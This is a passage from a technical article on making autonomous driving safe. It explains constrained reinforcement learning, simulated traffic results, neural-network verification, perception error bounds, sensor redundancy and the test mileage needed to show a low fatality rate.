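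"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The budget $d$ limits the expected total cost of an episode. If each collision has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, $d = 0.01$ appears to set a limit of one collision in 100 episodes.

The discount factor $\gamma$ complicates that reading. It is slightly below one, which keeps the sums finite but makes later rewards and costs count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten decisions a second, a collision 20 seconds into the episode counts as only 0.13 of a collision. A budget of 0.01 would allow more than seven such collisions in 100 episodes.

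### Adjusting the price of danger

Most constrained driving policies come from the Lagrangian method. Write $J_r$ for the expected total reward and $J_c$ for the expected total cost. The method combines them into one score,

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price of one unit of cost. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Drive some episodes with the current policy and estimate its reward and cost.
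2. Keep $\lambda$ fixed and change the policy slightly to raise the score.
3. Change the price to $\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Engineers choose the budget, and training searches for the penalty that achieves it. Here is an invented example with a budget of 0.01 collisions per episode and a step size of 1,000:

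| Round | Collisions per episode | Change in price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | +40 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.03 | +20 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −10 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −10 | 40 |
| 6 | 0.02 | +10 | 50 |

The policy reaches the budget in round 3, but it is still adapting to the high penalty and becomes more cautious than necessary. The penalty then falls until the policy starts crashing again. This oscillation can continue for a long time, and whether the final policy meets the budget may depend on when training stops. A smaller step size reduces the swings but leaves the policy over budget for longer at the start.

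A low limit on violations makes the penalty weight harder to adjust. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* that these methods often fail to reach zero violations because they have less to learn from as violations become rare. If a policy crashes once in 10,000 episodes, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains no crash about 90% of the time. The estimated crash rate is then zero, so the penalty weight falls regardless of the true risk.

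The cost estimates can also be too low. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) discusses methods that learn from stored experience of earlier policies and so need less new driving. In these methods, a neural network estimates the future cost of each action, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Training favours actions with a low estimated cost, so it tends to select those whose cost the network has underestimated. These methods also try unfamiliar actions without regard to their cost, so they can exceed the budget while collecting data.

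Li, Kooij and Spaan correct the first problem by discarding the lowest cost estimates. For the second, they shorten each exploratory step when the estimated cost would exceed the budget. They acknowledge that this doesn't control the danger while the estimates are unreliable, especially early in training. A real car would be most at risk during that period.

### Limiting the size of each update

Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and others introduced in 2017, controls cost at every update instead of waiting for a price to adjust. It considers only policies close to the current one, and among these it looks for the one with the most reward whose predicted cost is within the budget. The prediction uses data from the current policy, so it becomes less accurate as the new policy departs from the old one. Their theorem limits the resulting error:

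$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest permitted difference between the two policies, averaged over the states the old policy visits, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that a single action by the new policy can change the expected future cost in any state.

With $\delta = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is 14. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the total cost cannot exceed 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a cost limit of 0.01. Making $\delta$ a million times smaller would reduce the term to 0.014, but the policy would then hardly change at each update.

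The theorem also assumes that the old policy is within the budget, and that the program has the exact expected costs and solves each optimisation problem exactly. Practical versions estimate the costs from a limited number of episodes and solve a simplified problem. Hu and colleagues describe the method as requiring a lot of computation and being sensitive to errors from both the estimates and the simplification.

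### A limit in every state

A single budget for the whole trip lets a policy offset danger in one place with caution elsewhere. Engineers can instead require the expected future cost to stay within the budget from every state:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big] \le d \quad \text{for every state } s .$$

When each state has its own constraint, each state also needs its own Lagrange multiplier, the weight that training gives to the constraint. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, first presented at a conference in 2023, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025) trained a second neural network to output a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state. In theory, the multiplier is zero where the constraint is satisfied with a margin, and positive but finite where it is only just satisfied. Where no policy can satisfy the constraint, such as when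 a car is already sliding towards a wall, the multiplier grows without bound, and training cannot make the constraint hold. Engineers therefore have to restrict the requirement to states from which the car can still avoid danger, which again requires computing that set.

The network learns Lagrange multipliers from the states the car visits and must extrapolate to the rest. A limit on expected future violations also permits some crashes, unless that limit is zero. In Li, Yu and colleagues' junction tests, a policy with a multiplier for each state violated the constraints about as often as one with a single multiplier, and it got stuck more often.

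### What an average hides

Suppose 1% of episodes take place on ice and the budget is 0.01 collisions per episode. A policy that never crashes on a dry road but crashes in every icy episode meets the budget exactly. Without discounting, the CMDP constraint treats it the same as a policy that crashes at random in 1% of all episodes.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad end of the distribution. For a cost, CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. For the icy policy, it gives these values:

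| Share of episodes included | Average collisions in that share |
|---|---|
| All | 0.01 |
| Worst 25% | 0.04 |
| Worst 5% | 0.20 |
| Worst 1% | 1.00 |

A budget of 0.01 for the worst 1% therefore rules this policy out. A policy meets that budget only if the car crashes in at most one episode in 10,000 overall, and so in at most 1% of the icy ones.

When each episode contains at most one crash, a CVaR limit is just a stricter limit on the average, so an ordinary average with a budget of 0.0001 would have the same effect. The CVaR limit also doesn't identify ice as the cause. If only one episode in 10,000 were icy, the policy could again crash in every icy episode. A separate budget for icy episodes would prevent this, but the engineers would have to know in advance that ice matters and train on enough icy episodes. CVaR is more useful when costs vary in size, for example with impact speed,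 because it then gives more weight to severe crashes.

Li, Yu and colleagues applied CVaR to the reward instead of to a cost budget. Their program maximises the average reward in the worst 25% of outcomes. If the icy crashes fell in that quarter, they would count four times as much as in an ordinary average, but their number would have no limit. When they narrowed the share to 10%, violations generally fell further, but the policy began to treat normal traffic as hazardous and the vehicle stopped moving.

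### Results in simulated traffic

Li, Yu and colleagues compared their policies in highway-env, a simple traffic simulator. In the ordinary test, there were 20 vehicles per kilometre and the car had a random destination. In the dense test, there were 30 per kilometre and the car always had to turn left across traffic. A violation is a collision or a serious breach of the traffic rules. The unconstrained policy used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. Each cell gives the ordinary test first:

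| Policy | Episodes ending in a violation | Episodes in which the car got stuck | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.1%, 35.3% | 3.5%, 3.3% | 8.5, 8.7 m/s |
| Lagrangian, one price | 12.4%, 23.1% | 13.1%, 9.4% | 7.6, 8.1 m/s |
| Lagrangian, a price for each state | 13.6%, 22.3% | 22.1%, 21.6% | 6.6, 7.1 m/s |
| CVaR with an adaptive filter | 4.5%, 7.9% | 3.2%, 5.8% | 7.3, 6.7 m/s |

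The constraint cut violations by about 40% in the ordinary test and 35% in the dense one, and made the car slightly slower. The success rate in the ordinary test hardly changed, going from 75.4% to 74.5%, because the car got stuck instead of crashing.

Hu and colleagues found a smaller benefit in SUMO, another traffic simulator. On a long route with junctions, a roundabout and a motorway, SAC collided in 24% of test episodes and its Lagrangian version in 17%. Their own method, which also learns to predict how other drivers will react, collided in 5%. It collided about 284 times during its 2,000 training episodes on this route, compared with 556 times for SAC, but this is still far too often for it to learn on a public road. At two simpler junctions, SAC and its Lagrangian version performed almost identically, with collisions in 1% to 2% of episodes in three of the four traffic settings.

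At two successive sets of traffic lights, a simple rule-based driver collided in 3% of episodes, the same rate as Hu and colleagues' method. On the long route, the rule-based driver collided in 32% of episodes and ran red lights in 22%, so a good result on one kind of road is weak evidence of how a driver will perform on another.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, tested a Lagrangian policy in the CARLA simulator. Their roads resembled motorways, but the car could travel at no more than 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the surrounding vehicles started at 5 to 6 m/s. There were 24 vehicles nearby, with gaps of 10 to 20 m. In some tests, neighbouring vehicles occasionally forced their way into the car's lane. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision:

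| Task | No constraint | Lagrangian | Unsafe actions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 91.4% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Merging | 2.7% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Exiting | 37.9% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 95.0% | 62.1% | 7.1% |
| Merging, forced lane changes | 38.0% | 51.3% | 4.6% |
| Exiting, forced lane changes | 72.5% | 35.8% | 7.3% |

The constraint reduced collisions on two lanes but made merging more dangerous. When the car had to exit, the constraint halved collisions in the tests with forced lane changes. In the tests without them, it increased collisions, and the Lagrangian policy never took the exit. The last column shows Yan and colleagues' own method, which checks each action against a safe-distance formula. On a wider road, forced lane changes raised this method's collision rate from 0 to 13.4% and lowered its average speed from 7.3 to 6.7 m/s.

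The older experiments by Fischer and colleagues had faster traffic, with a target speed of 25 m/s on a three-lane motorway. Their constrained policy crashed or left the road in 31% of 1,000 episodes in light traffic and 54% of 1,000 in dense traffic. Some crashes may have been hard to avoid, because vehicles started about 25 m apart in light traffic and 15 m apart in dense traffic, while the RSS example at that speed required 40.5 m. When the researchers used the policy only to suggest trajectories to a conventional planner, the failure rates fell to 22% and 35%, and the car drove slightly faster.

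These four studies provide little evidence about driving on real roads, since none involved a real vehicle. Three of the policies received data on only four or six neighbouring vehicles. Yan and colleagues took the exact positions and speeds from the simulator, and Hu and colleagues leave realistic sensor noise to future work. Both groups compared their methods with human drivers, but those people were also driving in a simulator.

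Tests in unfamiliar traffic were limited too. Two studies, one by Li, Yu and colleagues and the other by Yan and colleagues, tested their policies in denser traffic than they had used for training, but with the same simulated drivers. Li, Yu and colleagues also blocked the junction with three crashed cars, and their filtered policy found a way round them, but this single example gives no failure rate. A CMDP's budget applies only to the mix of traffic in the training episodes.

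### Choosing the costs and the budget

Because collisions are rare in good driving, engineers usually add a cost for near misses and have to decide which ones count. For their constrained policies, Li, Yu and colleagues added a cost that begins when the gap to another vehicle or the road edge falls below 3 m and reaches its maximum at 1 m. They weight a collision or leaving the road five times as heavily as this distance cost. Hu and colleagues assign a cost of one to both collisions and running a red light, so running a red light at an empty junction counts as much as a serious crash.

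Policies can exploit loopholes in such definitions. Under the 3 m rule, a car following another at 9 m/s with 3.1 m between them is not penalized, although RSS would require about 10 m with the values from the earlier example. Fischer and colleagues use a better measure that combines distance with closing speed, but it ignores the closing speed along the road when the other vehicle is in a different lane. A policy could therefore prepare to pull out in front of a fast car without being penalized for that car's speed until both cars are in the same lane.

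Ending an episode at a collision stops costs from accumulating, so a policy that spends more than a few steps very close to another car can have a higher total cost than one that hits it immediately. Separate budgets for collisions and near misses would stop policies from trading one for the other.

The budget often has no connection with acceptable risk. Li, Yu and colleagues gave all five constrained methods in their comparison a limit of 0.2, which makes the comparison fair. But with their weight of five and discount factor of 0.99, a policy whose only costs are collisions ten seconds into the episode could collide in 11% of episodes and still meet that limit. Hu and colleagues limit a risk score to 0.5. The predicted probability of a violation makes up 90% of the score and the model's uncertainty 10%, so with no uncertainty, a probability of about 56% would meet the limit. Their policy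 did much better than that, probably because the training also penalised unsafe actions in other ways.

The unit of a collision budget also matters. For a car that crosses 100 junctions a day, a budget of 0.01 collisions per crossing allows an average of one collision a day. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the values in RSS. The case for regulators choosing a collision budget is at least as strong, because the budget explicitly sets how many crashes are acceptable.

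### Learning the limits from human drivers

Engineers could avoid writing the costs by hand if a program inferred them from good driving. *DRIVE* (2025) uses recordings of human drivers to estimate how plausible each movement is in its context, then plans trajectories using these estimates as soft rules. This could capture habits that no traffic code describes, such as how much room drivers give a cyclist on a narrow road.

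Many different rules fit the same recordings. Suppose every recorded driver stays at least one second behind the car in front. They may regard anything closer as forbidden, or accept half a second but find one second more comfortable. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in ordinary traffic but different behaviour when a driver is in a hurry, so more recordings of relaxed driving would not distinguish them.

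A program that infers rules from how people drive can rule out some possibilities if it knows what drivers want. If a driver could have saved a minute by passing on the right and didn't, a rule against it is a plausible explanation. But this requires an assumption about how much the driver values a minute, and the program can't distinguish a rule from a strong preference against passing on the right.

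Recordings also contain bad driving and few emergencies. In the merging scenes that Esterle and colleagues examined, about a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the car behind, so a program could learn that this is normal. In the Aachen campus recordings, no vehicle ahead braked hard, so a program trained on them might learn that hard braking is forbidden, even when a child runs into the road.

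### What the theory proves

For small problems, mathematicians can prove how much experience is enough. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári showed in 2022 that for a CMDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions, a program can find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and at most $\varepsilon$ over the budget from roughly

$$\frac{S\,A}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. A sample is one simulated action and its outcome. If the policy may not exceed the budget at all, the number is larger and depends on how far below the budget the safest policy can stay. When even the safest policy barely meets the budget, the program needs very precise cost estimates to tell which policies are acceptable.

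Bouton and colleagues' junction has about 23 million states and four actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01 collisions per episode, the formula gives about $10^{18}$ samples, which would take about 30,000 years to collect at a million samples a second. The formula covers the worst case for a problem of that size. Real traffic has regularities that make learning easier, but the theorem does not use them.

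Yan and colleagues trained a policy for 500,000 steps, describing each state with 29 numbers. Dividing each number into ten intervals would give $10^{29}$ states. Using a neural network makes this manageable, but relies on the assumption that similar states need similar actions. That assumption is usually right but occasionally disastrous, as when a small difference in position determines whether a pedestrian is hidden. Training may also settle on a policy that small changes cannot improve, even though a much better one exists.

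The theorem also assumes a simulator that the program can restart in any state, so it can sample icy roads as thoroughly as dry ones. Ordinary training includes ice only as often as it occurs in the episodes. Even with unlimited samples, the theorem would limit only the average cost in the simulator's traffic.

### Why constrain the training anyway

The method needs only a simulator and a way to measure unsafe behavior, not a proven rule for each situation. It can therefore be used at busy junctions, where reachable sets may fill the road and nobody has written a valid barrier function. In the harder tests by Li, Yu and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, it led to fewer collisions than the same algorithm without a constraint. Yan and colleagues' merging results show that engineers have to check for each task whether the constraint reduces collisions.

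Some requirements are also about averages. A car that brakes hard once an hour may be acceptable, but one that does so every minute would annoy its passengers and endanger the drivers behind. A budget for hard braking expresses this directly, because it limits how often the car brakes hard without imposing a dangerous ban.

Constrained training can also make a filter less disruptive. When Li, Yu and colleagues tested filters with fixed conditions, the car got stuck in more than 80% of episodes. Their risk-averse policy without a filter seldom got stuck but had violations in 10% of ordinary episodes. Combining the policy with a filter that relaxes its conditions when the policy seems reliable gave the 4.5% violation rate in the table. But relaxing the conditions gives up the safety proof, and the remaining violations are too frequent for a real car. A designer who wants to keep the proof has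 to keep the filter strict, and can then judge constrained training by how seldom the filter intervenes and how far the car gets.

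## Extending the guarantee to perception and neural networks

RSS calculates a required distance from each road user that the sensors have detected, and a safety filter uses the same detections to correct commands. If the cameras miss a pedestrian standing in the lane, every check passes and the car drives on. The proof is still valid because it assumes that the sensors detect every road user.

A wrong position can be just as dangerous. Fulton and others give a simple example in Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, where a car must not pass a stop sign. At speed $v$ and distance $D$ from the sign, the car may accelerate only if

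$$2bD \ge v^2 + (A+b)(A\epsilon^2 + 2\epsilon v),$$

where $b$ is its braking rate, $A$ its acceleration and $\epsilon$ the time between decisions. At 13.9 m/s, with $b = 6$ m/s², $A = 2$ m/s² and $\epsilon = 0.1$ s, the sign must be at least 18 m away. The proof treats $D$ as known, but a real car has to estimate it from an image. If the estimate is 5 m too long, the car may still accelerate 13 m from the sign, although it already needs 16 m to stop. IEEE 2846 excludes such errors, so complying with it does not rule this out.

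### No formula for a pedestrian

To include the camera in the proof, engineers would need a specification such as "whenever the image shows a pedestrian, the list contains that pedestrian". Nobody knows how to write "the image shows a pedestrian" as a formula over pixel values. A pedestrian may be a child in a costume, someone pushing a bicycle, or a pair of legs below an open van door. If such a formula existed, a program could evaluate it directly, and the car would not need a neural network to find pedestrians.

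Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, explain that engineers use neural networks to approximate functions that are impractical or impossible to define. Engineers therefore cannot prove that a network computes the right function, but they can prove that it has particular properties. Fulton and colleagues suggest several for vision: objects should not vanish from one moment to the next, their movements should be physically plausible, and certain changes in rotation or lighting should not affect the output. Checking for these properties would expose many errors, but a network that never reports a pedestrian would still satisfy all of them.

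### Checking a network over a range of inputs

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One such function, ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves any other sum unchanged.

Verification software takes a network $f$, an input region $X$ and an output property $Y$, and tries to prove that

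$$x \in X \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) \in Y.$$

For an image classifier, $X$ might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel. $Y$ would then contain every output in which the correct label has the highest score.

An exact method gives the problem to a constraint solver, which considers two cases for each ReLU neuron, depending on whether its input is negative. The network is linear within any combination of cases, so the solver can check each combination. But the number of combinations can double with each neuron, so a network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Landers and Doryab note that the problem is NP-hard. This means no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

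Bound propagation is faster. It calculates a range that certainly contains each neuron's output, one layer at a time. Suppose a small network chooses a car's acceleration $y$, in m/s², from its spare gap $x$, which is the distance beyond the required gap in tens of metres:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

An engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5 when $x$ is between 0 and 2. The simplest method, interval bounds, gives these ranges:

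| Spare gap $x$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Bounds on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

The upper bound of 2 in the first row combines the largest $h_1$ with the smallest $h_2$. These never occur together, because both neurons depend on the same $x$, but interval bounds don't account for this. Splitting the range at $x = 1$ proves the claim for the lower half. In the upper half, neither sum is negative, so a method that keeps formulas instead of ranges gives $y = x - (x-1) = 1$, which completes the proof for every $x$ from 0 to 2.

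Bound propagation never proves a false claim if the software is correct, but it may fail to prove a true one, as interval bounds did here. Splitting the problem and using formulas both reduce these failures but require more computation.

### Network sizes in the latest competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the best tools in the competition combine the two techniques and run on graphics processors. The largest network has 138 million parameters and takes images with 150,528 input values. But some of the problems for this network allow only a single pixel to change, so its size overstates the range of inputs the tools had to check.

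The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Three tools solved all 186 problems about ACAS Xu, a group of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, within 116 seconds per problem. When researchers first studied these problems, some took days and others never finished. The hardness result describes the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier.

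Engineers can also train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this may make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. One network classified 83.5% of unaltered photographs correctly, and for 66.0% its answer was proven to stay correct if pixels changed by up to 2 on a scale of 255. For changes of up to 8, a network of the same design had a proof for 35.5% and classified only 57.2% of unaltered photographs correctly, which is too few for a car to rely on.

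The verification tools can contain mistakes too. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that other software can check.

### Why small pixel changes do not cover fog

In one group of competition problems, the tools have to prove that networks that recognise traffic signs give the same answer when each pixel changes by up to 15. One of these networks recognises 96% of German signs but only 82% of Chinese signs from the categories the two countries share. A proof about small changes to a German photograph does not cover the Chinese signs.

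Making the region bigger does not solve this. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a pixel value of 30 and the road behind it 110. Fog that mixes the image equally with light grey (200) changes these values to 115 and 155. To include the foggy image, the region must allow pixel values to change by 85. But changes of only 40 can make the coat and the road both 70, so the region also includes an image in which the pedestrian has disappeared. A network that detected a pedestrian in every image in the region would also detect one on an empty road.

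A more promising method is to describe the change with a few meaningful numbers, such as fog thickness. The region then contains only foggy versions of the photograph, and the proof depends on the fog formula being realistic. The competition's MetaRoom problems apply this idea to camera movement, but the movements are tiny. One is a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 25 m/s covers in less than a millionth of a second. Unfamiliar objects are harder still, because no formula turns a photograph of a pedestrian into every kind of person the car might meet.

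### Estimating distance and parking a car

Another group of competition problems comes closer to what a proof about driving must cover. Each problem joins two networks. The first takes a requested distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and generates a small camera image of a vehicle ahead. The second estimates the distance from the image. The property to verify is that when the five inputs stay within small ranges, the estimate stays within a slightly wider range around the requested distance.

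The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and the images are 32 or 64 pixels wide. The two best tools each proved the property in 8 of the 21 problems, found counterexamples in 12 and left one undecided.

This design avoids the problem of the missing specification because the first network receives the correct distance as an input. But if that network generates an image with the vehicle at the wrong distance, the tools may find a counterexample even though the estimate matches the image. The proof also covers only images that the network can generate, so it does not apply to an overturned lorry if the network never generates one.

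In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues studied a network that parks a simulated Audi. Its inputs include 61 laser distance measurements at each of five successive moments. They chose three difficult scenes and used Marabou, a verification tool, to check for six dangerous combinations of commands, such as at least 90% throttle with sharp left steering beside a parked car. Marabou showed that the network produced none of them.

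But each check covered a single recorded input, so running the network once on that input would have given the same answer. The researchers then added random noise and repeated each test 1,000 times. In one test, the network gave the forbidden commands in 11% of cases. With stronger noise it often kept the car still, although its training had not included such noise.

These examples check one output at a time, but each command a car carries out changes what its sensors measure next. Sasaki (2026) describes a companion competition for this closed-loop behaviour. Landers and Doryab point out that using a network repeatedly makes verification harder to scale.

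### Limits on perception error

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and assume limits on its error, called a perception contract. The safety proof then holds whenever the error stays within those limits. For example, a contract might allow the measured gap to be at most 2 m too long and the leader's measured speed to be at most 1 m/s too high. In the earlier RSS example, both cars travel at 25 m/s and the required gap is 40.5 m. Under this contract, the leader may be travelling at only 24 m/s, which raises the required gap to 43 m. Since the measured gap may be 2 m too long, it must be at least 45 m.

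Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a percentage limit on position error can be misleading. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is 150 m from a stationary vehicle. The car should start braking at 3 m/s² if the vehicle is in the car's lane, but can continue if the vehicle is beside the road. A position error of 5 m is 3.3% of the distance, but it is enough to confuse the two cases. The researchers therefore measure sideways position in lane widths.

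A contract also has to limit how often the sensors miss an object and how long they take to report one, because adding a few metres to every gap does not protect a pedestrian the sensors have not reported.

Conformal prediction derives an error limit from data. Engineers collect $n$ measurements for which they know the true distance, sort the errors by size and take the one at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

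where the brackets mean rounding up. The next error is no larger than this with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 999 measurements and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is the 990th smallest error. The method treats the network as a black box, so it also works for networks that are too large to verify exactly. Two tools in the 2026 competition offer it, but Ladner and colleagues note that one of them can then give only probabilistic guarantees.

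The probability is correct only if the old and new measurements are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change how likely the data are. The new error is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the old ones. The same reasoning gave the 1 in 329 chance that the next braking manoeuvre on the Aachen campus would exceed all those recorded.

Driving easily violates this condition. Errors measured in summer may be much smaller than those in the first snow of winter. Consecutive video frames are also closely related, so a car that misjudges a distance in one frame will probably misjudge it in the next.

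Even when the condition holds, the guarantee limits only the average failure rate, so most failures could occur at night, just as a policy can meet a collision budget and still crash whenever the road is icy. At ten measurements a second, a 1% failure rate amounts to 360 failures an hour. The method gives a finite limit only when $\delta$ is at least $1/(n+1)$, so a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ would require about a billion measurements.

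### Redundant sensors and the billion-hour target

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want fewer than one dangerous sensing mistake in $10^9$ hours of driving. Such a mistake is either a miss, which makes a dangerous situation look safe, or a ghost, which makes a safe one look dangerous and could cause sudden braking in front of another car. Showing directly that a system meets this target would take more than a billion hours, or a year of driving by 3.3 million typical American drivers.

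They propose three independently designed sensing systems that vote on whether the situation is dangerous. The combined system then makes a mistake only if at least two of the three make the same kind of mistake. Let $p$ be the highest probability of a miss, and also of a ghost, in any one system per hour. The researchers assume that the probability of two systems making the same kind of mistake is at most $c\,p^2$, where $c = 1$ if the systems fail independently. There are three pairs of systems and two kinds of mistake, so

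$$\Pr(\text{dangerous mistake}) \le 6\,c\,p^2.$$

With $p = 10^{-5}$ and $c = 1$, the bound is $6 \times 10^{-10}$, which meets the target. They conclude that about $10^5$ hours of data are enough to test each system separately. A stricter test, at 95% confidence, requires about 230,000 hours without a mistake, which is still realistic. The arithmetic therefore supports the claim if $c$ is close to 1.

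The table shows what happens to the bound when failures are related, with $p$ still at $10^{-5}$:

| How the systems fail | $c$ | Bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | $6 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Only in the worst 1% of hours, but independently within them | 100 | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Any two systems share 1% of their mistakes | 1,000 | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ |

If any two systems share 1% of their mistakes, the bound is 600 times the target. To meet the target, $c$ must be below about 1.7, which means any two systems can share no more than one mistake in 60,000.

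The proposed tests cannot show this. A system with $p = 10^{-5}$ makes about one miss in $10^5$ hours, so the data would contain almost no misses to compare. Measuring the rate of shared mistakes directly would take billions of hours, which the design was meant to avoid.

The case for independence therefore rests mainly on how the sensors work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that radar works well in bad weather but can make errors around metal objects, while cameras handle metal objects well but bad weather poorly. Fog may cause a camera to miss an object and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to detect one that isn't there. These differences should prevent many shared mistakes. But a lorry can hide a pedestrian from every sensor, and if developers train all three systems on similar data, the same unusual object may be missing from each training set.

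*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) makes a similar argument for two systems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. It counts only failures that would make the car break the RSS rules, which makes the requirement easier to meet. Missing an object 50 m from the road, for example, does not count. If each system has such a failure once in $10^4$ hours and the failures are independent, both fail together once in $10^8$ hours.

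But if the two systems share 1% of their failures, they fail together once in $10^6$ hours. Weast calculates that a million cars with that failure rate would have one accident an hour, and suggests that society might not accept this.

Having only two systems also makes ghosts harder to handle. If the car brakes whenever either system reports danger, it brakes for every ghost from both. Weast considers this braking mainly uncomfortable, provided that other drivers keep a safe distance. In the recorded merging scenes, they often did not.

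### Driving without an object list

An end-to-end network such as PilotNet produces no object list, so RSS has no gap to check, reachability analysis has no starting positions to work from, and a perception contract has no measurements to bound. Engineers can still prove that small pixel changes barely affect the steering, but proving that the steering is right for the scene would require a specification even harder to write than the one for a pedestrian.

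SANDRA and VLM-CASE avoid this difficulty because their language models only suggest decisions or label the weather and road surface, while conventional software handles the distances. An end-to-end vision-language model that turns images directly into a planned path lacks this separation. Such models can also have billions of parameters, many times more than the largest network in the 2026 verification competition.

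Developers can add a second perception system that produces an object list for a safety filter. Fulton and colleagues built a small version of this design, called FOSSIL. Its policy learns from whole images, while a separate program finds dangerous objects by comparing parts of the image with stored pictures. A monitor then blocks actions that would break the safety rules. The proof holds regardless of how the policy works, but only if the second system finds every relevant object.

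Developers can also train the driving model to output a list of objects or a written explanation along with its path. This helps them find faults, but the path doesn't have to follow from either output. A model could report a pedestrian and still plan to drive through the crossing. If a filter uses the model's own object list, a single error inside the network can leave a pedestrian off the list and also produce a path that ignores them.

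Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, considered it unrealistic to verify every part of an autonomous system and thought monitoring the system while it runs was among the most promising alternatives. Fulton and colleagues were more hopeful, calling pessimism about formal methods for autonomous control "premature". They argued that test driving alone would require an unrealistic number of miles, and that even a small software change would mean starting again. They proposed combining learned policies with monitors, writing specifications for vision, and having the car correct its model of the world when its predictions fail.

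Later results support their optimism about the tools. Software now solves the ACAS Xu problems in minutes and can prove some properties of networks with millions of parameters. Specifications for vision have progressed much less. Fulton and colleagues wanted properties that hold over time, such as objects not vanishing, but the traffic-sign and distance problems in the 2026 competition still cover only one image at a time.

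FOSSIL is weak evidence about cars because the researchers tested it on *Road Runner*, an Atari game. Stored pictures work well there because the game draws each object much the same way each time. The researchers also tried penalising the policy for proposing unsafe actions, which might have made it less dependent on the monitor, but the policy performed worse and did not learn to avoid unsafe states.

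## Testing the assumptions against real traffic

Engineers have to observe traffic to learn whether real drivers brake within the limit that a proof assumes, because they cannot prove this mathematically. They can count how often an assumption fails, or let the finished car drive and count its crashes. Either way, they are estimating the rate of a rare event from a limited amount of driving.

### How many miles are enough

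In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued against relying on test mileage to show that self-driving cars are safe. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, or 30 million miles at an average of 30 mph. They wanted self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer, a target they drew from airbags and aviation, and verifying that would take 30 billion miles of driving.

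Even these distances are too short for a confident answer. A car that has fatal accidents at exactly the human rate has a 37% chance of driving 30 million miles without one. A car twice as dangerous still has a 14% chance. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $r$ after $n$ hours without an accident, engineers need

$$e^{-rn} \le 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

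Statisticians call this the rule of three. It triples the distances in the 2017 argument:

| Claim | Fatal accidents per hour | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as a human driver | $10^{-6}$ | 90 million |
| Ten times safer | $10^{-7}$ | 900 million |
| A thousand times safer | $10^{-9}$ | 90 billion |

A single fatal accident along the way raises each distance by more than half.

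Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that changing one line of the planning code restarts the mileage count, because the change could introduce a new failure. They also consider miles on empty roads weak evidence of safety. They make the same complaint about disengagements, when a human test driver takes over, because a company can avoid them by testing in easy places. The link between near-accidents and accidents also probably does not hold in the rare, difficult cases.

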